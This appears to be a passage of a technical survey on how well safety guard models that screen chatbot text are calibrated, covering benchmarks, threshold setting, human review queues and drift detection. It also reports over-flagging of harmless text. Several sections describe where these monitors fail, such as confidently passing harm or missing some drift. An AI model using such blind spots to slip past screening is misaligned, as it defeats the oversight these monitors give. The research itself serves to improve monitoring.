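Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats. ATBench consists of long agent records in a new layout. PolicyGuardBench pairs agent records with a written policy, and DynaBench does the same with other interactions. They also trained versions of UniGuard without one or both of the extra losses. The table gives ECE in per cent and F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

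| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average ECE | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, no further tuning | 49.2 | 41.4 | 39.5 | 43.4 | 23.6 |
| New data, cross-entropy only | 38.6 | 37.8 | 22.1 | 32.8 | 55.7 |
| Cross-entropy and contrastive loss | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 | 30.0 | 69.2 |
| Cross-entropy and calibration loss | 10.6 | 8.9 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 48.2 |
| All three losses (UniGuard) | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 68.7 |

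UniGuard's average ECE is 35.4 points lower than that of the model it started from. Training on the new data with ordinary cross-entropy accounts for 10.5 of these points. Adding the calibration and contrastive losses accounts for the other 24.9, nearly all of it from the calibration loss. A classifier can be well calibrated without being accurate. The version trained without the contrastive loss has an F1 of only 48.2, but its confidence is low enough to match its poor accuracy.

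On ordinary prompts and responses, average ECE stayed at 6.5%, and ECE on each test changed by no more than 1.1 points. In this set-up, the original guard was already fairly well calibrated on such texts, so there was less to correct.

A guard tuned on the right format can still give poorly calibrated probabilities. AgentDoG, built for agent records, had the highest F1 on ATBench (71.1) but an ECE of 33.6%. PolicyGuard, built to detect policy violations, had an F1 of 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench and an ECE of 15.2%, higher than UniGuard's. These guards differ from UniGuard in size, data and objectives, so the comparison is only suggestive.

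The team also compared the calibration loss with three corrections that leave the weights fixed.

| Correction | ATBench (%) | PolicyGuardBench (%) | DynaBench (%) | Average ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 | 30.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 22.4 | 20.7 | 12.3 | 18.5 |
| Contextual calibration | 17.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 15.3 |
| Thermometer | 9.1 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| UniGuard's calibration loss | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 |

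Thermometer came within about two points of UniGuard, and UniGuard's lead may be partly chance. Temperature scaling should leave F1 unchanged, but on PolicyGuardBench F1 was 64.7 with temperature scaling and 66.8 without any correction, so the results for different methods apparently come from separate training runs.

The weak result for temperature scaling is little evidence of how well the method could work with better data. Pham and colleagues fitted the temperature on held-out examples from their own rewritten cases. They did not try fitting it on labelled examples from each benchmark, which an operator with a hundred labels could do.

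UniGuard's results apply to new formats, and Pham and colleagues do not claim they extend to new kinds of harm. A language model wrote most of the tuning examples, and real agent records may be messier.

### LLaDA-Guard's likelihood ratio

LLaDA-Guard scores a text by how well it can reconstruct the text under each label. This works because its base model, LLaDA, is a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. Lek and colleagues compute the score in four steps:

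1. Place the label "unsafe" beside the text and hide a random 15% of the text's tokens.
2. Have the model predict the hidden tokens. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the actual tokens, and scale the sum up to the length of the whole text.
3. Do the same with the label "safe".
4. Subtract the "safe" result from the "unsafe" one, and average over three random choices of hidden tokens.

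When LLaDA-Guard judges a response, the prompt stays visible and only tokens in the response are hidden. The result, s, estimates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, p(x | unsafe) / p(x | safe), where x is the text. Bayes' theorem turns this ratio into a probability. If π is the share of unsafe texts,

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \frac{\pi \, p(x \mid \text{unsafe})}{\pi \, p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) + (1-\pi) \, p(x \mid \text{safe})}$$

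Lek and colleagues assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so π and 1 − π cancel. Dividing the top and bottom by p(x | safe) then gives

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + 1} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

For any other share π, the log-odds of "unsafe" are s + ln(π / (1 − π)). The table shows how far the equal-share probability can be from the correct one, even if s is exactly right.

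| Score s | 50% unsafe (assumed) | 13% unsafe | 5% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 13% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 52% | 28% |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 74% |

LLaDA-Guard labels a text unsafe whenever s is above 0, a threshold that suits data in which half the texts are unsafe. Where only 5% are unsafe, the threshold should be about 2.9. Verdict-token guards tuned on balanced data have the same problem, although their formula does not show the assumed 50% rate.

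The assumption explains little of LLaDA-Guard's calibration error on public benchmarks. The model's ECE is 4.0% on ToxicChat, where 13% of prompts are unsafe, but 16.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 31% are, which is closer to one half. The kind of text and the definition of "unsafe" probably matter more.

Random noise in s also causes error. In a text of 200 tokens, the method hides 30 and multiplies the sum of their log probabilities by 6.7. If a single hidden token has a log probability 0.5 higher under "unsafe" than under "safe", it adds 3.3 to that estimate of s, enough to move a probability from 50% to 97%. Averaging over several random choices of which tokens to hide reduces this noise. On validation data from Aegis 2.0, Lek and colleagues found that ECE improved consistently when they used several choices instead of one. However, averaging takes more computation. Three choices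 and two labels require six passes through the model, compared with one for a verdict token.

### Evidence for the new scoring method

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of the 13 guards compared, but its scoring method may not be the reason, because the guards also differ in base model and tuning data. LLaDA-Guard's training loss also includes ordinary cross-entropy on the final probability, which trains the score to match the labels directly, much as in training a verdict-token guard.

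The paper's closest test uses the same weights to score texts by the likelihood ratio and to predict a verdict token. Over five datasets, the likelihood ratio had an average AUPRC of 91.6, compared with 88.9 for the verdict token, and its average F1 was about 4 points higher. Lek and colleagues did not report ECE for the verdict-token version, so the test does not show how the scoring method affects calibration. The test also favours the likelihood ratio, because they had tuned the weights for that method. A fairer test would tune a second copy of LLaDA to predict the verdict token on the same 40,000 examples and compare the two copies' ECE.

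Other experiments suggest why the method could help. A verdict-token guard can lower its loss by relying on a few telltale words, while LLaDA-Guard also has to predict the rest of the text. In one experiment, which revealed XSTest prompts to the guards a tenth at a time, verdict-token guards often jumped from a low score to near certainty at one suspicious phrase, while LLaDA-Guard's scores changed more gradually. LLaDA-Guard also depended less on the prompt when it judged responses. An unsafe prompt raised its average score for safe responses by 10 points, compared with 39 for Qwen3Guard.

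### Training for consistent verdicts on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos trained guards with the same target score for all paraphrases of a text to make verdicts consistent, but this also changed calibration. The table shows ECE on BeaverTails before and after this training, with and without a fitted temperature. The starting values differ slightly from those given earlier for the same guards because the paper reports a separate measurement.

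| Guard model | Before (%) | After training (%) | Temperature only (%) | Training and temperature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28.7 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 12.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6 | 18.2 | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 4.7 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.7 | 13.0 | 8.7 | 4.5 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.4 | 42.8 | 32.2 | 22.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.4 | 44.4 | 38.5 | 23.7 |

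The largest reduction from training alone is about 35%, for the smaller Llama Guard, although the paper's abstract gives up to 40%. Both Granite Guardian models, which were the best calibrated at the start, got worse. Their best temperatures after training were 0.75 and 0.57, both below 1, so the training had left them underconfident. The training seems to make scores less extreme in general, which helps an overconfident guard but harms one that was already well calibrated.

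Pinneri and Louizos's comparison of target scores casts doubt on the fundamental connection they see between consistency and calibration. Averaged over the six guards, ECE was 27.3% both before training and after training with the mean of the paraphrases' scores as the target. With the median as the target, it rose to 28.7%. Only the cautious target, which usually leans towards "unsafe", lowered it, to 24.2%. Yet the mean target generally made verdicts more consistent than the cautious one did. The direction in which training moved the scores therefore seems to matter more than consistency. More than half of the responses in BeaverTails are unsafe, and Llama Guard 3 tends to miss unsafe texts, so shifting its scores towards "unsafe" would help it there. On mostly harmless traffic, the same shift could increase the error.

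The table may also understate how much temperature scaling can improve calibration. The fitted temperature was exactly 5 in 6 of the 12 cases, which suggests the search stopped at an upper limit.

### ResponseGuard and reasoning guards

Some recent guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Na built ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard, to test whether this is necessary for judging chatbot responses. It compares a vector representing its input with six learned reference vectors, two for safe content and four for harmful content. The score rises as the input more closely resembles the harmful references.

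ResponseGuard had an ECE of 4.3%, and fitting a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%. Na compared it with GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard that writes about 238 tokens per verdict. The two had similar F1 scores on responses (77.3 for ResponseGuard and 76.6 for GuardReasoner-VL), but 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were at zero or one.

Na reports no ECE for the reasoning guard, but with all-or-nothing scores like these, it would be close to the error rate. ResponseGuard misclassified about 17% of its test cases, so if it had given the same verdicts with all-or-nothing scores, its ECE would have been about 17%.

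The two guards were trained on the same public collection of 123,093 examples, but the written reasoning was removed for ResponseGuard. They also differ in base model and training objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Why reasoning makes scores extreme

A label-only guard estimates p(unsafe | X), the probability that text X is unsafe. If a guard writes reasoning r first, its verdict token gives p(unsafe | X, r). When r ends by explaining why a request is dangerous, the verdict is almost certain to be "unsafe". The score then mainly reflects how clearly the reasoning supports the verdict, which can be just as clear when the verdict is wrong.

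The usual tuning data strengthens this effect because each example contains reasoning that supports the correct label. If 70% of a group of similar texts are unsafe, a label-only guard that cannot tell them apart learns to score each at 0.70. In a reasoning guard's tuning data, an argument for "unsafe" comes before 70% of the verdicts and an argument for "safe" comes before the other 30%. The guard can predict every verdict in this data from the argument, so its loss is lowest when its confidence is close to 100%. On a new text, the guard writes the argument itself, and that argument may be wrong.

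Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, cut off a model's reasoning after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless prompt, it rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. The average over all harmless texts that the models wrongly flagged rose similarly. This happened both in a model tuned for safety and in general-purpose models without such tuning, so the tuning data cannot be the only cause.

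One possible remedy is to have the guard reason about the same text many times and average the scores. If 70% of the attempts ended in "unsafe", the average would be about 0.70. But the attempts have to disagree for this to work, and Na found that two attempts by GuardReasoner-VL gave different verdicts on only 2.5% of texts. With scores this close to zero or one, averaging would leave mean confidence at about 97% or higher, far above the accuracy that the guard's F1 suggests.

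*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports a more controlled test of accuracy on text. Two copies of a small Llama model were trained on the same examples, one with written reasoning and one without. Their F1 scores were almost identical, both about 81.4. The study did not measure ECE.

Reasoning does not always raise ECE. If a guard's confidence is near 100% with or without reasoning, ECE falls when reasoning prevents mistakes, and Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning usually improved accuracy. This may be why the Llama model that Hu tuned on written reasoning had a much lower ECE than the original. Reasoning can therefore lower a guard's ECE while making its scores less useful for finding its mistakes.

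Extreme scores can also damage the ranking of texts, and a fitted temperature cannot repair that damage. Chegini and colleagues tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on safety data and set the threshold so that the model wrongly flagged at most 1% of safe texts. It caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 did not solve the problem. The next table shows the share of unsafe texts that QwQ-32B, a general-purpose reasoning model, caught at the same 1% limit on false alarms.

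| Source of the score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved the numbers that models stated, but they were still worse than the token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues suggest that models use too few distinct values for an operator to set a precise threshold.

Chegini and colleagues found that averaging the token-based scores from a run with reasoning and a run without it worked better than using either score alone for detecting answers that their source documents do not support. On questions about COVID-19, at a 1% false alarm rate, QwQ-32B caught 27% of such answers without reasoning, 71% with reasoning and 79% with the averaged score. They did not report whether averaging also lowers ECE, or test it on safety classification.

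## Thresholds, human review and drift after deployment

An operator turns a guard model's score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. The usual threshold is 0.5, but some guards, such as the one in *OpenGuardrails* (2025), let the operator choose another. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

Suppose a text has a probability p of being unsafe. Blocking it is a mistake if it is safe, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful block. The expected cost of allowing it is p times the cost of missed harm. Blocking costs no more than allowing when

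$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{block}} \le p\,C_{\text{miss}}, \quad \text{or} \quad p \ge \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this threshold for classifiers in general. Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| Cost of missed harm, relative to a wrongful block | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
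| 9 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

Suppose an operator assigns a loss of 1 to blocking a safe text and a loss of 9 to allowing an unsafe one. The operator should then block any text whose probability of being unsafe is above 0.10. If 15% of a group of similar texts are unsafe, allowing them gives an average loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 per text and blocking them gives 0.85, so the operator should block them. If an overconfident classifier scores them at 0.02, the operator allows them, and the average loss is 0.50 higher per text. If the two losses were equal, the threshold would be 0.5 and the same error would not change the decision, because 0.02 and 0.15 are both below it.

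Temperature scaling never changes a decision at a threshold of 0.5, but it can at any other threshold. Here, a temperature of 2.2 would raise the score from 0.02 to 0.15, so the operator would block the texts.

The cost of an error can also differ from text to text. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent card payment costs the amount of the payment. For a safety classifier, failing to flag instructions for a weapon is worse than failing to flag an insult. If the scores for each category of harm are calibrated, an operator can calculate each category's threshold from the costs of its errors alone.

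### Tuning a threshold on labelled data

An operator with labelled in-domain texts may not need calibrated scores, because they can try every threshold on those texts and keep the one that best balances missed harmful texts against false alarms. For example, if a temperature of 2.2 would calibrate the guard, a threshold of about 0.008 on its raw scores gives the same decisions as a threshold of 0.10 on the calibrated scores.

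Elkan recommends searching for a threshold this way when a classifier ranks examples well but gives them extreme probabilities. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, also note that the search requires only an accurate ranking. In *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (2006), Sheng and Ling compared the search with the formula using decision trees, and the searched threshold led to lower costs on nine of twelve datasets.

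Adjusting the threshold can also improve guard models. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that the F1 scores of ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 peaked at a threshold near 0.1. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) had guards judge whether cases broke written regulations, a task outside their training. Refitting the threshold on ten labelled pairs raised Qwen3Guard 8B's F1 from 0.16 to 0.80. WildGuard's F1 rose from 0.12 to 0.72, which is only slightly better than the 0.67 it would get by flagging every case if half the cases are violations.

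A tuned threshold works as long as the traffic, policy, costs and classifier stay the same, but a change in traffic alone can make it unreliable. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a chatbot's internal signals. They set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated dataset. On harmless prompts from real users, it flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chatbot. When they set the threshold on other real-user prompts, it flagged 3.2% to 5.4%. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports a similar problem for images with text. Thresholds set for 5% false alarms on one benchmark gave 2.6% to 27.0% on another.

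Ling and Sheng point out that a change in the share of unsafe texts has the same effect as a change in the relative weights given to missing an unsafe text and blocking a safe one. Suppose an operator tunes a threshold of 0.10 on data that is half unsafe, then uses it on traffic that is 5% unsafe. If nothing else has changed, the best threshold on the same scores is now 0.68, and keeping the old one would block far too much.

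An operator that kept the labelled texts can search them again for a new threshold if the relative weight of false positives and false negatives changes. Each policy needs its own labelled set and search, though, and a very low or very high threshold may depend on only a few texts. Calibrating the scores for a policy also takes labelled data, but the calibrated scores can then be used to set a threshold for any weighting of the two errors.

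Classifiers can share a tuned threshold only if their scores mean the same thing. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that kept false alarms to 2% ranged from 0.205 to 0.725 across the models. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered F1 by 28 points. An operator who replaces a guard or takes the highest score from several guards faces the same problem.

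Calibrating on data from other domains can be worse than not calibrating at all. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studied language models as judges, accepting judgements with a confidence of at least 0.5 and abstaining on the rest. Platt scaling fitted on other domains pushed many scores below 0.5, so the share of accepted judgements fell from 74% to 37%. The expected loss per judgement rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

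### Safety-Flag

Safety-Flag, the benchmark Hu published in September 2026, measures separately which mistakes a moderator makes, how well calibrated it is, and how well its confidence identifies its mistakes. It draws 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful, from each of seven public datasets: BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiChat, ToxiGen and Ethics (a set of everyday moral judgements).

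Hu asked six general-purpose models the same question about every item, with A to flag it and B to leave it. He used the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence. He fitted one temperature per model on a random half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this 20 times.

| Model | Temperature | ECE before (%) | ECE after (%) | Errors, all items (%) | Errors, most confident half (%) |
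|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 13.6 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9 | 3.7 | 17.3 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4 | 5.1 | 20.5 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8 | 3.5 | 25.5 | 12.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5 | 4.8 | 32.2 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8 | 11.8 | 46.4 | 33.2 |

All six models were overconfident, and a single temperature reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitting and test items came from the same seven datasets, so these are in-domain results. Scaling did not change the labels or the order of the items by confidence, so the last two columns are the same before and after.

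Llama-3.1-8B was about equally confident on harmful and harmless items, but it wrongly flagged most of the harmless ones. Its ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones.

ECE by class shows the direction of a model's mistakes more than its calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has an error within each class. Suppose it flags 100 texts as unsafe with 70% confidence, and 70 of them are unsafe. Its accuracy is 100% on the unsafe texts, 30 points above its confidence, and 0% on the safe ones, 70 points below. An operator also cannot use ECE by class to judge a new text, because its true class is unknown. Measuring the error separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts would be more useful.

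The next table compares the average general-purpose model with four dedicated guards on the same items, excluding Ethics, which is outside the guards' policies. AURC, where lower is better, is the average error rate as the operator automates a growing share of the items, starting with the most confident verdicts.

| Model | Harmless items flagged (%) | Harmful items missed (%) | ECE (%) | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
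| General-purpose average | 32.9 | 18.2 | 20.5 | 0.140 |
| Aegis-Guard 7B | 18.7 | 16.7 | 7.6 | 0.083 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 0.069 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 0.094 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8 | 50.2 | 17.8 | 0.174 |

All four guards flagged fewer harmless items than the general-purpose models did on average, but two of them missed far more harmful ones. Overlap with their tuning data explains only part of the guards' lower ECE. On datasets with no documented overlap, their average ECE was 13%.

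To compare models for a particular use, Hu calculates a cost from the share of harmful items, π, and the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, λ:

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

FA is the share of harmless items flagged, and Miss is the share of harmful items missed. If 5% of items are harmful and each error counts as 1, the average loss per item is 0.12 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B. If a miss counts as 10 instead, the losses are 0.36 and 0.22, so Qwen2.5-32B becomes the better choice. When both errors count equally, however, passing every item unchecked would give a loss of only 0.05. The models' verdicts don't suit the low share of harmful items or the weights given to the errors, and raising the threshold might reduce the loss more than changing the model.

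Changing the prompt can also invalidate a threshold. When Hu swapped the meanings of the letters A and B, the share of harmless Ethics items that OLMo-2-7B flagged rose from 3% to 73%.

### Choosing items for human review

If reviewers can check half of all items, an operator will usually send them the half with the least confident verdicts. This selection depends only on how the verdicts rank by confidence. OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B have almost the same ECE in Safety-Flag, but reviewing half the items cuts the error rate on the rest by about two thirds for Qwen and by less than a quarter for OLMo. OLMo's mistakes are spread more evenly across its confident and unconfident verdicts, and temperature scaling can't change this because it preserves the ranking.

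Calibration matters if the operator sets a fixed limit, such as reviewing every verdict below 90% confidence. At a higher temperature, more verdicts fall below that limit and go to review, but their ranking by confidence stays the same.

Adding an offset to the log-odds, as in Platt scaling, can change the order in which verdicts go to review. Suppose a guard that leans towards "safe" gives two texts "unsafe" scores of 0.05 and 0.93. The first verdict, "safe", has a confidence of 95% and the second, "unsafe", has 93%, so the second goes to review first. Adding 2 to the log-odds of "unsafe" changes the scores to 0.28 and 0.99. The first verdict's confidence falls to 72%, and it now goes to review before the second.

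The models in Safety-Flag also stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six models, these scores had a lower ECE than the token probabilities but were worse at ranking mistakes. An operator who chose between the two by ECE would therefore pick the stated scores and get the worse review queue.

Reviewing the least confident verdicts makes sense when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If missed harm carries a loss of 9 units, a wrongful block 1 and a review 0.5, then for a text with probability p of being harmful, the expected loss is 9p if it is allowed and 1 − p if it is blocked. Review has the lowest expected loss for scores between about 0.06 and 0.50, assuming reviewers are always right. A text with a score of 0.10 should go to review even though the guard gives it a 90% probability of being safe, and a text with a score of 0.55 should be blocked without review. These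 limits are absolute probabilities, so using them requires calibrated scores.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict is correct. The small model uses the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it called the case inconclusive. In a test with GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's moderation dataset, the small model sent 148 verdicts to human reviewers, while the best simple confidence measure sent 331. They report a cost of $38 with the small model, $132 with the confidence measure and $127 with no review.

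Those costs overstate the benefit of review. The formula leaves out the cost of any error a reviewer catches, but also subtracts that cost from the total, so it counts the saving twice. If the saving is counted once, the published figures imply a cost of about $123 for the trained predictor and $219 for the simple measure. The predictor still costs much less than the simple measure, but only slightly less than having no review. A review in this study costs 64% as much as an error, so it saves money only when a verdict is more than 64% likely to be wrong. A calibrated guard with two labels never reaches that level at a threshold of 0.5, because its verdicts are at most 50% likely to be wrong.

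### Finding errors behind confident verdicts

Reviewing by confidence will not find harm that a guard confidently labels safe. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, look for such errors in the guard's internal state. Their method, published in August 2026, has four steps:

1. Label several thousand pairs of prompts and responses under the operator's policy.
2. Separate the pairs by the guard's verdict. For each verdict, train a small linear classifier, called a probe, to estimate from the guard's internal state whether the verdict is correct.
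3. Calibrate each probe with Platt scaling on further labelled pairs.
4. Reverse any verdict that is less than 50% likely to be correct.

The method uses separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a "safe" verdict can be wrong only by missing harm and an "unsafe" one only by blocking something harmless. Using separate probes led to more correct verdicts than using a shared one in all 60 paired comparisons. On held-out pairs from the same datasets, the probes' expected calibration error was only 1.1% to 1.4%.

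On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the probes of Llama Guard 3's internal state caught 70% of the unsafe pairs that the guard had passed, while probes that used only its confidence score caught 22%. On WildGuardMix the figures were 35% and 10%. On both datasets, the internal state contained information about the guard's mistakes that the confidence score did not.

GPT-5-Nano supplied the labels, so the probes learned its interpretation of the policy. Measured against the datasets' human labels, the corrections improved all three guards on PKU-SafeRLHF, but on WildGuardMix they lowered WildGuard's accuracy from 98.7% to 95.7% and Llama Guard 3's from 95.0% to 94.6%.

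### Detecting drift without labels

An operator can use the same probes to detect changes in a guard's errors. The share of blocked texts is a poor warning sign because new harmful text that the guard misses counts as passed traffic. Sandoval and Topcu instead count how often a probe gives a verdict a low probability of being correct, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. A statistical test compares these counts with the rates in an initial period of normal traffic and raises an alarm when evidence of an increase builds up.

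They tested this with Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix. After 2,000 normal items, they gradually mixed in one category of harm that was absent from the probes' training data, until it made up 30% of the traffic. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs (ten for each of ten categories), typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of the traffic. It also raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs without drift. The probes are not essential for detection, since a standard test for changes in the distribution of scores also detected all 100 cases, though slightly later, at 13.4%, and with no false alarms.

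After an alarm, the operator needs new labels to measure the guard's error rate. The probes' average estimate matches the guard's actual accuracy only while the probes are calibrated to current traffic, and drift can undo that calibration. In the experiment, each alarm led to up to four rounds of 300 labels for refitting the probes, plus 300 for testing them. A repair counted as successful if the share of harm caught and the share of safe texts blocked were each no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the drift.

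Refitting the probes succeeded in 79 of the 100 cases and took a median of 600 labels across all 100. The refitted probes caught more harm than the old ones in only 44 of those 79. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several new categories one after another, two of the later ones raised no alarm because the normal traffic used for comparison already contained so much harm that the counts barely changed.

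### Retuning on 480 labels

If refitting the probes fails, the method's last resort is to retune the guard itself. Sandoval and Topcu tried this once, after an influx of disinformation. They tuned Llama Guard 3 on 480 labelled pairs from the traffic at the time of the alarm, about 14% of which belonged to the new category. Training took about six minutes, and they repeated it with five random seeds. The table shows the results on 3,420 other pairs with the same mixture.

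| System | Unsafe pairs caught (%) | Safe pairs blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 76.3 | 4.7 |
| Original guard with refitted probes | 78.6 | 3.2 |
| Retuned guard | 82.5 | 7.5 |
| Retuned guard with refitted probes | 79.1 | 3.1 |

Retuning made the guard catch more harm but also block more safe texts, so much of its effect may have been a shift towards labelling texts "unsafe". An operator could get a similar shift by lowering the threshold. With the probes added, the retuned guard was hardly better than the original.

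The original guard may not have needed retuning. It had failed a test of 300 pairs, but only 47 were unsafe, so each one it missed lowered the share of unsafe pairs caught by about 2 percentage points. With refitted probes, it passed the same standard on a larger test of 2,820 pairs. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that their experiment does not show retuning was necessary.

They did not report the retuned guard's ECE or tune a second copy on 480 general safety examples, so the experiment cannot show whether it mattered that the tuning data matched the new traffic. It does suggest that a small update need not damage performance on the old traffic, because the number of correct verdicts on 1,290 pairs from before the drift changed by at most four.

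## How guard-model evaluations measure and report calibration

Operators who use a guard's scores to set thresholds or review limits need to know how far to trust those scores. In 2024, Liu and colleagues urged developers to evaluate calibration whenever they release a new guard, but several major releases since then report mainly F1 scores. Independent audits provide some of the missing calibration measurements, but these can differ by a factor of three for the same guard on what appears to be the same dataset.

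### What releases disclose

The model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports recall, false-positive rate and F1 on a private test set. On English chatbot responses, the guard catches 69% of unsafe texts and wrongly flags 11% of safe ones. The card for its predecessor, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, reports the same kind of results and adds XSTest. The newer card leaves out competing guards because they follow different policies. That is a fair reason not to rank guards against each other, but Meta could still have computed Llama Guard 4's expected calibration error (ECE) on the same test set.

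Recall and false-positive rate are still useful, because an operator can combine them with the share of unsafe texts in its own traffic to estimate how many of the flagged texts are unsafe. If 5% of responses are unsafe and both rates carry over, only about 25% of the responses that Llama Guard 4 flags will be unsafe. The operator cannot tell from these rates whether a response with a score of 0.95 is more likely to be unsafe than one with a score of 0.55.

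*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes Alibaba's guard model as providing "calibrated confidence estimates", but its main benchmark tables contain only F1 scores. It reports thresholds of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses. A calibrated classifier gets its best F1 at a threshold of 0.5 or lower, so the 0.8 threshold suggests that the guard's response scores are too high. The team may also have chosen it to reduce false alarms.

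YuFeng-XGuard's confidence score is also unusual because it is the probability of a single category, the one named by the guard's first token. If the guard assigns 40% to drug crimes, 30% to dangerous weapons and 30% to safe, the total probability of harm is 70%, but the score is only 40%, so the guard passes the text at a threshold of 0.5. An ECE for this guard would depend on whether the evaluator used the leading category's probability or the total probability of harm.

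| Guard | Calibration results | Threshold | Test data and tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | None | Not stated | Private test set |
| Qwen3Guard (generative version) | None | Strict or loose mode | Tuning sources not named |
| YuFeng-XGuard | None in the main tables | 0.5 for prompts, 0.8 for responses | S-Eval and BeaverTails appear in both |
| LLaDA-Guard | ECE, Brier score, log-likelihood, confident errors | 0.5 | Different collections |

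Even an F1 score can depend on a choice that an operator could not make without seeing the labels first. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8-billion-parameter model an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt datasets, but it uses the higher-scoring of strict and loose mode for each dataset. Strict mode scores higher on Aegis (91.4 against 76.0) and loose mode on ToxicChat (82.8 against 68.9). With either mode fixed for all seven datasets, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competing guard, PolyGuard.

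The same report plots precision and recall on four datasets, which helps to interpret calibration errors. For example, WildGuard has a high ECE on OpenAI's moderation dataset, and the plots show that it flags too much there because its policy is stricter than OpenAI's.

### Overlap between tuning and test data

A guard model tuned on a test item will probably label it correctly and with high confidence, so overlap between the tuning and test data can make both F1 and ECE look better than they would on new texts.

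YuFeng-XGuard's developers built much of its tuning data from S-Eval, a safety benchmark whose harm categories they also adopted as the guard's policy. They then used S-Eval as one of seven tests of response classification. YuFeng-XGuard 8B has the highest average F1 over the seven tests, 85.7, compared with 82.6 for Qwen3Guard 8B in loose mode. Without S-Eval, Qwen3Guard leads with 85.9 to YuFeng-XGuard's 84.9. Sharing a policy and a style of prompt with a benchmark gives a guard an advantage even if its tuning data contained none of the test items.

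Some overlaps between tuning and test data are harder to see. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists HH-RLHF as part of the tuning data for the first three generations of Llama Guard and two ShieldGemma models. Aegis, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF all take some of their prompts from HH-RLHF, so these guards may have been tuned on some of the test prompts, with different responses or labels.

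### Scores from moderation services

A moderation service may score texts from 0 to 1 by severity rather than probability, so a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that a text has an 80% chance of breaking a rule.

These scores can still rank texts well, so AUPRC remains meaningful. To compute an ECE, an evaluator must use labelled texts to convert the scores into probabilities. If 30% of the texts with a severity grade of 4 are unsafe under the operator's policy, a grade of 4 becomes a probability of 0.30. The resulting ECE measures the service and the conversion together, and an operator with a different policy would need a new conversion.

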